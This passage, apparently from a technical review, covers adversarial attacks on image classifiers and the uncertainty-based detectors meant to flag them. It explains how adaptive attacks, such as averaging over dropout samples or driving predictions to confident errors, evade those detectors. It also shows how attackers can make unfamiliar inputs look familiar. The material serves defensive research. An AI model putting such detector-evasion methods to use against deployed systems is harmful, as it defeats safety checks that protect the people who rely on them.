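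How well a method detects unfamiliar inputs also depends on the type of input. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and related methods as highly as deep ensembles, based on tests with images from other datasets. When Mucsányi and colleagues used mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs instead, DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. Adversarial examples are closer to the corrupted photographs in one respect, because they still show the original object.

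Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on several tasks. One task, a direct test of epistemic uncertainty, was to find the images on which a model did worse than the best possible predictor would. On CIFAR-10 images, the methods' ranking on this task was almost unrelated to their ranking in detecting unfamiliar images, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.04. They explain that the ideal detector of unfamiliar images depends only on how common an image is inside and outside the training data, not on whether the model classifies it correctly. A sign reader that is good at passing its likely mistakes to the driver may therefore be poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

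Results also change with the dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues found that methods ranked quite differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in nine of thirteen tasks. As they made the ImageNet photographs noisier and blurrier, accuracy fell below 25%, but the uncertainty estimates still separated right from wrong answers almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell along with accuracy.

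## Are uncertain predictions easier to attack?

Within one network, it often takes a smaller change to an image to overturn a prediction that was uncertain on the unaltered image than one that was confident. This is exactly true of linear classifiers and roughly true of most adversarially trained image classifiers that researchers have measured. When different networks are compared, however, the one that is less certain on average can be either easier or harder to attack.

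### The linear case

Suppose a linear sign reader chooses only between "30" and "80". It multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

The result is called the logit. The answer is "30" if $z$ is positive and "80" if it is negative, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$. An attack that moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, as in the earlier linear example, shifts the logit by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, so the smallest successful change is

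$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{|z|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to 50. A clear photograph with a logit of 2 has a confidence of 0.88, and an attacker must change the pixels by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 to change the answer. A faded photograph with a logit of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.62 and needs a change of 0.01. The common attack budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is therefore enough for the faded photograph but not for the clear one. Because the logit is divided by 50 for every image, ranking the images by confidence always gives the same order as ranking them by the smallest successful change.

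With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the distance to each boundary for a network's last layer, which is linear. Under a per-pixel budget, this distance is the lead over the rival divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. The nearest boundary may not be the runner-up's. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 2 and 1, "30" leads "80" by 3 and the stop sign by 4. If the absolute weight differences add up to 150 for "80" and 400 for the stop sign, an attacker needs a change of 0.02 to get "80" but only 0.01 to get the stop sign.

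The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. A prediction of 40% for one class and 10% for each of six others has lower confidence and higher entropy (1.75 nats against 0.69) than a prediction of 55% and 45% for two classes. But its logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is about seven times as wide.

### Why the rule fails between networks

Now multiply all the weights and the bias of the two-class sign reader by 3. Every logit triples, but so does the sum of the absolute weights:

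| Photograph | Sign reader | Logit | Sum of absolute weights | Confidence | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | original | 2 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Faded | original | 0.5 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Clear | multiplied by 3 | 6 | 150 | 0.998 | 0.04 |
| Faded | multiplied by 3 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

The sign reader with tripled scores is more confident about both photographs but exactly as easy to attack, because tripling the scores changes no label and therefore doesn't move the decision boundary. The same holds for any deep network whose last-layer outputs are tripled, which is temperature scaling with $T=1/3$. A much larger factor can push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, and PGD can then fail even though the network is still vulnerable.

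One network can also be both less confident and more robust than another. Suppose another linear sign reader has absolute weights that add up to only 10, and its logits for the same photographs are 1 and 0.25. Its confidences are 0.73 and 0.56, lower than those of the original, but the attacker needs changes of 0.1 and 0.025, two and a half times as large. The faded photograph is easier to attack in both sign readers, but the less certain sign reader is more robust. Studies that compare images and studies that compare models can therefore both be correct even if they report opposite correlations.

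### Why it can fail within a deep network

Close to a given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient of the logit at that image:

$$\varepsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{|z(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient values, and it now varies from image to image. If the clear photograph has a logit of 2 and a sum of 400, the smallest change that overturns its prediction is 2/400, or 0.005. If the faded one has a logit of 0.5 and a sum of 10, the smallest change is 0.05. A change one tenth as large is therefore enough to overturn the confident prediction. The formula gives only an estimate, because the gradient can change on the way to the boundary.

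The rule can fail even when the network has a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steep it can be. If the logit can never change by more than $L$ per unit of input change, an input with logit $z$ is at least $|z|/L$ from the boundary. With $L=50$, the clear photograph is at least 0.04 away and the faded one at least 0.01, but the faded one could still be 0.1 away. Ngnawé and colleagues make this point about networks with a Lipschitz bound. They suspect that the rule holds where the network's earlier layers preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary.

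An input can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to its distance from a decision boundary. Manunza (2021), in *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, plotted entropy for classifiers of points on a plane. An ordinary network had high entropy near the decision boundary, which fits the premise in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) that entropy rises as an input approaches the boundary. A Gaussian-process method, which accounts for distance from the training data, also gave high entropy in regions without training points. An unfamiliar type of road sign could be uncertain in this way and still need a large change before its predicted label changes.

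### Measurements across inputs

The most direct evidence comes from Ngnawé and colleagues, who tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each of 10,000 test images, they ran FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, with no upper limit on its size. They compared the sizes of these changes with the logit margins on the original images. To check their measurements, they used them to compute robust accuracy at 8/255 and compared it with AutoAttack's results. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

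For 30 of the 32 networks, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between margin and distance was between 0.68 and 0.85. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two measures agree on which of two images is easier to attack in about seven of eight pairs. The margin was also a good detector of images whose classification an attacker could change within 8/255, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. However, a threshold that caught 95% of these vulnerable images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones.

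The two exceptions, both on CIFAR-10, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. At the threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images, they also flagged about 83% of the robust ones, so the margin is almost useless for telling them apart. Both networks came from training methods designed to enlarge the distances to the boundary directly, but two networks are too few to conclude that the methods caused the low correlations. The networks' internal features still contained some information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 images with measured distances to train a small additional network that estimates distance from those features, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

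How well the rule held did not depend on how robust the network was. The exception with a correlation of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, one of the highest in the study, while a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19% had a correlation of 0.83. A designer who wants to use a sign reader's margin therefore has to attack that sign reader on a sample of images first.

These results do not extend to ordinarily trained networks. An attacker can change such a network's prediction for nearly every image by altering the image slightly, so there are hardly any robust images to separate from the vulnerable ones. Ngnawé and colleagues left these networks out for that reason. They also warn against treating a vulnerable image as a misclassified one, because an image close to the decision boundary can be on either side of it.

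*Predicted Robustness as QoS for Deep Neural Network Models* also compares inputs, but it uses a separate predictor trained on the outputs of a convolutional network's intermediate layers instead of the output uncertainty. On several datasets, the predictor's estimates had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.61 with the robustness values that an attack-based search found. Like the results from Ngnawé and colleagues' small network, this suggests that the inner layers contain information about vulnerability that a confidence score can miss.

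Qin, Wang and colleagues found in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* that easily attacked inputs are more likely to have poorly calibrated predictions. The stated probability is therefore least trustworthy on the images where a warning would be most useful. This is compatible with a strong rank correlation between uncertainty and ease of attack, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the images.

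Some methods already assume that uncertain predictions are easier to attack. One is the selective adversarial training in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, which measures uncertainty by entropy. *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) applies the assumption in reverse, using adversarial perturbations, computed with randomly assumed labels, to estimate the model's uncertainty. Both methods compare inputs within one network, where the assumption is best supported, but it may not hold in a new network.

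### Comparisons across models

Two studies with overlapping authors both compare models and seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things. *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (Shen, Chen and Wang, 2020) associates robustness with less uncertainty. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) found a positive correlation between robustness and prediction uncertainty, as summarised in Wang and colleagues' survey of robustness assessment.

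The 2020 study is about the weights. Shen and colleagues trained LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers, and noticed that adversarial training left most weights of the first layer close to zero and a few far from it. They named this pattern the Min-Max property and tried to produce it without adversarial examples. Their training loss adds a penalty on the absolute size of the convolutional weights and subtracts one on their squares:

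$$L + \lambda\|W\|_1 - \mu\|W\|_2^2$$

They measured uncertainty as "fuzziness", which is highest for weights of size 1 and approaches zero for weights that are very small or very large. On CIFAR-10, the fuzziness of the first layer was 0.284 after ordinary training, 0.159 after adversarial training and 0.0016 with the Min-Max loss. They tested six attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy for some of these tests, including two comparison models that had only one ordinary penalty each:

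| Test | Ordinary training | Penalty on absolute weights | Penalty on squared weights | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 59.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 63.5% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 16.7% | 29.4% | 34.2% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary penalty on squared weights achieved about 85% of the Min-Max model's gain under PGD, without the loss of clean accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against all four models. It searches for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed limit per pixel, so this result does not show how large the changes had to be.

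Shen and colleagues' theoretical argument is incomplete. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that mostly-zero weights give a smaller average gradient than weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. But smaller weights also shrink the logits, as in the rescaling example, so a smaller gradient does not by itself mean that the decision boundary is further away.

Fuzziness is also not a reliable guide to predictions, because it can change while they stay the same. In a network like LeNet, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the outputs for every image unchanged, along with the smallest successful change to each image. But a first-layer weight of 1 becomes 0.01, and its fuzziness falls from 0.69 to 0.06. The study is evidence about a way of training small networks and hardly bears on whether uncertain predictions are easier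 to attack.

The 2022 study measured prediction uncertainty, meaning low confidence. Chen and colleagues explain the positive correlation between uncertainty and robustness by the position of the decision boundaries. In their account, a model with higher prediction uncertainty keeps its boundaries as far as possible from the data of each class, which makes it harder to attack. They also proposed raising uncertainty deliberately to reduce the loss of accuracy in adversarial training.

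This does not conflict with the findings of Ngnawé and colleagues, who compared images within a network. The linear sign reader with a weight sum of 10 shows how both findings can be true. The causal part of the explanation is weaker, since multiplying the weights by a number between 0 and 1 makes any model less certain without moving its boundaries. Adversarial training also tends to raise the entropy of predictions, so a comparison that mixes ordinarily and adversarially trained models could show a positive correlation between uncertainty and robustness even if uncertainty did not improve robustness.

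Training for uncertainty alone is a better test of whether uncertainty affects robustness. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2020) tried two methods on several datasets, and neither provided consistent robustness by itself. Entropy maximisation subtracts a multiple of the output entropy from the loss, which rewards spread-out predictions. Label smoothing trains the network towards, say, 90% for the correct class instead of 100%.

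### Six detectors for laptop stickers

*Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (Lu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) measured both uncertainty and robustness in an industrial system. The Danish Technological Institute uses robots to remove stickers from used laptops, and the software first has to locate each sticker. Lu and colleagues tested six of the institute's object detectors on 150 real photographs and two sets of 150 computer-generated ones. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using 20 passes and nine dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They made ten adversarial versions of every image with Dense Adversary Generation, an attack that tries to change the label of every object in the picture.

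The least uncertain detector was not the most robust. RetinaNet_v2 had the lowest uncertainty on four of five measures, including entropy and the spread of the predicted boxes. Faster R-CNN_v2 had the best robustness score for accuracy on both generated sets, while several detectors scored close to the maximum on the real photographs. SSDLite had the highest entropy and usually the lowest robustness. The results for these six detectors are too mixed to establish whether less uncertain detectors are generally more or less robust.

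The way robustness is scored limits the comparison. The robustness score for accuracy is the average accuracy over the original image and its ten attacked versions, minus the average difference between them. A detector whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.85 under attack scores 0.76, while one that stays at 0.70 scores only 0.70, even though the attack had no effect on it. A separate score for robustness in terms of uncertainty also includes the level of uncertainty, so RetinaNet_v2 ranks first on it partly because of how the score is defined.

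Lu and colleagues added dropout layers to the detectors after training, placing them in the intermediate feature layers of the RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN models but in the final detection layers of SSD300 and SSDLite. The placement may explain some of the difference in uncertainty between the two groups.

Across images that had not been attacked, the study found that higher entropy went with lower detection accuracy for all six detectors, with Spearman rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.53. These correlations concern ordinary mistakes, so testing whether uncertain images are easier to attack would require comparing each image's uncertainty with the accuracy lost to the attack, or with the smallest change that makes an attack succeed.

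## Does uncertainty reveal an attacked input?

Uncertainty often reveals an attack that stops as soon as the predicted label changes. It is much less useful against an attack that continues, because the network's uncertainty is then often lower for the attacked image than for the original. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for a change that produces both a wrong label and low uncertainty. Early studies relied heavily on weak attacks, which made detection look easier than it is.

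### Flagging attacks by dropout variance

Feinman and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a network 50 times with dropout switched on and measured how much the outputs varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t\|^2 \;-\; \Bigl\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr\|^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities in pass $t$, $T$ is the number of passes, and $\|p\|^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. $U$ is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If half of the sign reader's passes give 90% to "30" and 10% to "80", and the other half give 70% and 30%, $U$ is 0.02. The detector flags an image when $U$ exceeds a threshold.

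They tested several attacks on images that the networks had classified correctly. One was the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. They ran it in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued for a fixed number of steps well beyond that point. They also used JSMA, which alters a few pixels by large amounts, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack. The table gives the share of images for which the attack raised the dropout variance:

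| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| CW | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The two BIM rows come from the same networks and use the same measure of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, continuing the attack reduced the share of images with increased uncertainty from 83.4% to 4.0%. A detector that flags high variance would miss nearly all the images from the longer attack.

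The study's main results were better, with an AUROC of 0.926 on digits and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, but they came from the full detector, which also estimated how close an image's internal features are to those of the training images. Continued BIM lowered this density estimate for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the combined detector still detected the attack. Feinman and colleagues also fitted the combined detector on examples from the same attacks they used to test it.

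### An attacker who knows about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) tested ten published detectors, including one based on dropout variance. With 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02, it detected 96% of digits attacked with FGSM or JSMA and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of untouched digits. At 30 images per second, wrongly flagging 1% of images would still mean 18 false alarms per minute.

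They then used their own attack without adapting it to the detector, which caught 75% of the attacked digits and 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The basic CW attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it only just pushes the image into the wrong class. That close to the class boundary, switching off different units can easily change the answer, which would explain the high variance.

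Their first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an additional class and searched for an image that the network would assign to the target class instead. The detector still detected 60% of the resulting images. The CW attack uses a constant to balance the size of the change against the loss, which works only if the loss stays on a similar scale throughout the search. Dropout variance depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant worked. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the detector resists adaptive attacks.

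The second attempt avoided the variance formula altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ random dropout patterns, which gave them $K$ fixed networks, and looked for one small change that would make all of them give the target label:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_j(x')$$

The term $\ell_j$ is large while network $j$ still predicts another class, and $c$ is the balancing constant. If all the sampled networks predict the wrong label, networks with other dropout patterns will probably predict it too, and the variance will be low. This attack fooled the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

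The detector did make the attack harder. On digits, the average Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is nearly visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1 but remained invisible. A length of 1.1 is equivalent to changing each of the image's 3,072 values by about 5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. They compared the difficulty to that of finding an adversarial example that transfers to another network, because the attacker does not know the exact dropout pattern.

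This also means that an attacker needs little access to the target network. Attacks computed on one digit-recognition network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Making the changes to the images 15% larger raised this to 98%.

Two further results weaken the idea that attacks push images away from the data. On CIFAR-10, the density estimate that had complemented dropout variance was higher for the attacked image than for the original in 80% of cases. A general statistical test for differences between two sets of images also failed to distinguish attacked from natural CIFAR-10 images, even with 10,000 images in each set. Another detector did find a clear difference on digits, but only because the attack had changed the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the original digits and which an attacker can leave unchanged.

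### The case for epistemic uncertainty

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal changed the training loss to correct dropout's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. The new loss makes the approximation cover more of the weights that the true posterior allows. They then tested whether the resulting uncertainty would reveal attacks on images of digits.

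With FGSM, an ordinary network made confident mistakes, while the dropout networks gave wrong answers with high entropy, which kept rising as the attack grew stronger. A second attack used up to 40 small steps to try to make the networks classify the digits 1 to 9 as "0". The ordinary network confidently classified a 7 as a 0, while the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. Once a dropout network became confident, the attacked image also looked like a 0 to a person.

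Li and Gal concluded that epistemic uncertainty could help identify adversarial examples, but they plotted the entropy of the average prediction, which measures total uncertainty. They described the results as initial. They did not test attacks designed to keep the entropy low, and they used only images of digits.

Smith and Gal argued more directly for using epistemic uncertainty, because total uncertainty would raise false alarms on sloppy but genuine digits. They tested this by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produces an image like a double exposure, which resembles no training image. Averaging the codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, produces an ambiguous shape that could still be handwriting. Entropy (total uncertainty) was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information (epistemic uncertainty)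 was clearly higher only for the pixel averages. Blends of 3,000 random pairs showed the same pattern. If attacked images resemble the pixel averages more than the ambiguous handwriting, mutual information is better than entropy for detecting them.

They also explained why the earlier detector's dropout variance had worked. The variance is the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, so it tends to rise and fall with it. In the earlier example, where half the passes give "30" a probability of 60% and half give it 40%, the summed variance and the mutual information are both 0.020. If the probabilities are 95% and 5% instead, the summed variance is 0.405 and the mutual information is 0.495.

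Smith and Gal used dropout to estimate a digit classifier's uncertainty across an autoencoder's latent space. They found "holes", regions far from the training data where the network was confident about meaningless shapes, including one it classified as a "2". The holes may occur because dropout explores the area around only one solution, and a small ensemble of dropout networks filled some of them. They thought better uncertainty estimates would make networks harder to fool, but that dropout alone was not a convincing defence.

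Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer, and applied dropout only to that layer. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of untouched and noisy ones. For BIM with a budget of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.728 and entropy only 0.071, so attacked photographs usually had lower entropy than unattacked ones. For a single-step attack with the same budget, the AUROC was 0.557 for mutual information and 0.426 for entropy. The results seemed to confirm that epistemic uncertainty detects attacks when total uncertainty fails.

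### Errors in the cats-and-dogs test

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three errors. One concerned batch normalisation, a step in the network that rescales values. It uses the average and spread of the current batch of images during training, but should use fixed values during testing. The code left it in training mode and processed the untouched, noisy and attacked photographs in separate batches. The batching alone could therefore make the outputs differ between the groups, which would help the detector to separate them.

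Another error was that the code cut off the noisy photographs' pixel values at 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255. This destroyed most of each image and left the noisy photographs looking much alike. The network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them. Because these photographs counted as unattacked, separating them from the attacked ones counted as a success for the detector.

The remaining error weakened the attack. The network already produced probabilities, but the attack software treated them as raw scores and applied softmax again, which makes probabilities more even. The sign reader's probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% would become about 55%, 23% and 22%, so the attack would follow the gradient of a distorted loss.

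With the errors corrected, even the original ten-step attack evaded the detector. If the detector worked, accuracy should rise as the network rejects its most uncertain inputs, because most of these would be attacked photographs. Instead, accuracy stayed flat or fell, and epistemic uncertainty was no better than total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of rejection rates instead of recalculating the AUROC, so there is no corrected value to compare with 0.728. The correction removes the main experimental support for using mutual information, but the argument about ambiguous digits still holds.

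### A test with half the images attacked

Feng and colleagues then ran their own test on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10. Half the images were clean and half were attacked. They rejected the most uncertain images first, at rates from 0% to 99%, and averaged the network's accuracy on the remaining images over all these rates. They call this average selective accuracy.

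Suppose half the images are attacked, and the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are rejected. Feng and colleagues treat this rise as a straight line, so accuracy averages 75% over the first half of the rejections and 100% over the second, or 87.5% overall. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50%. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first and scores 12.5%.

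The true curves bend slightly. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, a perfect detector that has rejected 50 attacked images leaves 100 correct answers out of 150, or 67%, where a straight line would give 75%. The worst attainable score is therefore about 15% and the best about 85%.

They compared dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their PGD attack took 40 steps, all aimed at causing mistakes. An adaptive version, PGD+, added 40 steps that reduced the total uncertainty. Each step used the average of ten predictions, each made with a different sample of the weights.

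| Method | Digits, FGSM | Digits, PGD | Digits, PGD+ | Clothing, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational inference | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Uncertainty did detect FGSM attacks. The highest FGSM scores are somewhat inflated, because correct classifications also raise the score and some networks still classified a fair share of the attacked images correctly. But variational inference scored 75.0% on digits even though the network classified only 2.6% of the FGSM images correctly, so most of that score came from detection.

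Under PGD, the three approximate methods scored well below 50% on every dataset, so rejecting uncertain images gave lower accuracy than rejecting images at random. The attack did not have to target uncertainty to have this effect, because driving the prediction towards certainty also lowers both total and epistemic uncertainty, as Smith and Gal had pointed out.

Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on digits stayed above chance against PGD+, although it misclassified almost every image attacked with PGD. Its sampled networks may differ more from one another, making it harder to find a change that misleads them all with confidence. The advantage was smaller on clothing, where its score fell to 47.7% under PGD and 41.3% under PGD+. Feng and colleagues could run the method only on a small network with about 100,000 parameters, so this test does not show how it would do on a large one. They also stopped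 improving their attacks once these had broken the methods, and a stronger attack might lower the 60.2% score.

Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that anyone with a reliable detector of adversarial examples could build a robust classifier from it, given enough computation. Robust classification has been very difficult to achieve at the usual perturbation sizes, so a claim of reliable detection needs evidence as strong as a claim of robust classification would.

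### Hiding unfamiliar inputs

A sign reader may also use uncertainty to reject objects it was not trained to recognise, such as billboards. Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make unfamiliar images look familiar to a network. Half of each test set came from the usual data and half from a different dataset. For example, the digit networks also received pictures of clothing, and the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers. Every answer to an unfamiliar image counted as wrong, so the same scale applies. The attack changed only the unfamiliar images, trying to lower the network's uncertainty about them.

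Without an attack, the digit networks scored about 84%, close to the maximum. With PGD, the scores fell to 20.0% for dropout, 18.0% for variational inference and 15.5% for function-space variational inference. On CIFAR-10, all three fell to about 15%, so the networks rejected nearly all the genuine images before the house numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47.2% on digits, slightly worse than random rejection. FGSM was again much weaker and reduced the CIFAR-10 scores by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

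This failure is more serious than missing an altered label, because a car that relies on its uncertainty estimate would accept the manipulated billboard and prompt the driver about real signs.

### Why uncertainty rises in some tests and falls in others

Attacks can lower the uncertainty of CLIP, a model that links images to text, as well as its accuracy. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can handle categories it was not specifically trained on. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked it on 16 datasets with PGD, CW and AutoAttack, using 100 steps and a budget of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64.5% to between 0.5% and 4.1%, depending on the attack, and the entropy of its predictions also fell on most of the datasets.

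The opposite results on digits do not contradict this. The sign reader shows what can happen to entropy as an attack moves an image from "30" to "80":

| Stage of the attack | "30" | "80" | Stop sign | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.27 |
| Label about to change | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.78 |
| Some steps later | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% | 0.27 |
| Many steps later | 1% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.09 |

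An attack that stops when the label changes leaves the entropy high, while one that uses its whole budget to increase the loss can leave it lower than it was before the attack. This fits the two versions of BIM and the contrast between FGSM and PGD in the tests by Feng and colleagues. FGSM takes only one step and often leaves the image in a region where the model is uncertain, but it also produced confident mistakes in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues.

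An attack's effect on uncertainty can depend more on the attacker's objective than on the attack's strength. The basic CW attack ends near the decision boundary, where dropout variance is high. The same attack has a setting that produces a more confident wrong answer but requires a larger change to the input. In the CLIP study, the CW attack ran for 100 steps with a fixed perturbation budget, and entropy fell on most datasets. Studies that use different versions of the CW attack can therefore correctly report opposite effects on uncertainty.

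It also matters which uncertainty a study measures. In the third row of the table, the attacked image has the same entropy as the original, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Mutual information might still separate them if the 93.6% is an average of passes that disagree. An attack computed on the network without dropout can leave this disagreement in place, while one computed on the average of many passes tends to remove it.

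A detector could instead flag images with unusually low entropy. Reversing the detector's ranking in the cats-and-dogs test would change the AUROC from 0.071 to 0.929, although the original value came from the faulty code. An attacker could also evade this detector by stopping at the third row instead of the fourth.

In regression, unlike classification, a network can output its prediction and its uncertainty separately. Moving a distance estimate from 3 metres to 5 does not in itself reduce the variance, whereas raising the probability of a wrong class to 99% necessarily reduces the entropy. Amini and colleagues applied FGSM to their evidential network, which estimated the distance to each point in a photograph of a room. As they increased the perturbation budget, both the errors and the reported uncertainty grew. They presented the experiment as a check on the uncertainty estimate, not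 as a defence. They used a single-step attack, and the experiment doesn't show whether the uncertainty would still rise under an attack that also targets the uncertainty outputs.

### Retraining CLIP to restore its uncertainty

Earlier methods for making CLIP more robust mostly trained it to match each attacked image to the description of the correct class. Lu and colleagues wanted the model to preserve two more things under attack, its relative preferences among all the classes and the total evidence behind them. They therefore reinterpreted CLIP's output as a Dirichlet distribution, the kind that evidential classifiers use. CLIP computes a similarity $s_k$ between $-1$ and 1 for the image and the description of class $k$. The evidence for that class is

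$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k+1}{\tau'}\right), \qquad \tau' = 0.07$$

and the epistemic uncertainty for $C$ classes is $C/(\sum_k \alpha_k + C)$. Subtracting 0.1 from every similarity would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it would reduce the total evidence by a factor of about 4. A training method that compares only probabilities cannot notice this change.

During retraining, the text part of CLIP stays fixed and only the image part changes. For each training image, the computer generates an attacked copy with PGD and reduces the loss

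$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_{\text{attacked}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_{\text{clean}})\bigr)$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct label for the attacked copy. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, to pull the attacked copy's Dirichlet distribution towards that of the clean image. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

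Comparisons between versions of the loss show that both the Dirichlet distribution and the direction of the divergence matter. The accuracies are averages over the 16 datasets, with a budget of 1 for the attack:

| Training | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 3.5% |
| Label term only | 43.8% | 29.9% |
| Label term and matching of probabilities | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| Label term and matching of Dirichlet distributions | 54.2% | 32.2% |
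| The same, with the divergence reversed | 36.7% | 25.0% |

Retraining largely corrected the drop in entropy under attack and made the relation between the uncertainty of clean and attacked images more consistent. Matching the Dirichlet distributions preserved much more of the accuracy on clean images than training on labels alone, but the retrained model was still about 10 percentage points less accurate on them than the original CLIP. The method also did poorly on images very different from CLIP's original training data. On satellite photographs, clean accuracy fell from 42.7% to 19.3%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%.

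Lu and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty estimates identified mistakes, not how well they separated attacked images from clean ones. Their attacks tried to change the label but did not try to keep the uncertainty at a normal level. The retrained model has therefore not been tested against the kind of adaptive attack that defeated the dropout detector in 2017.

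## Are Bayesian networks and ensembles harder to fool?

Bayesian neural networks are about as easy to fool as ordinary ones when researchers attack them correctly. The main argument for their robustness is a theorem about idealised networks, and the experiments that seemed to confirm it contained errors. Ensembles can become somewhat more robust if training gives their members different weaknesses, but this helps little against an attacker who targets all members at once. A Bayesian neural network can become much more robust if its training includes a model of the attacker, although researchers have shown this only on small problems.

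### Why the gradients might cancel

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss. A Bayesian network averages over many settings of the weights, so one way to attack it is to average their gradients as well. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that under certain conditions this average is zero:

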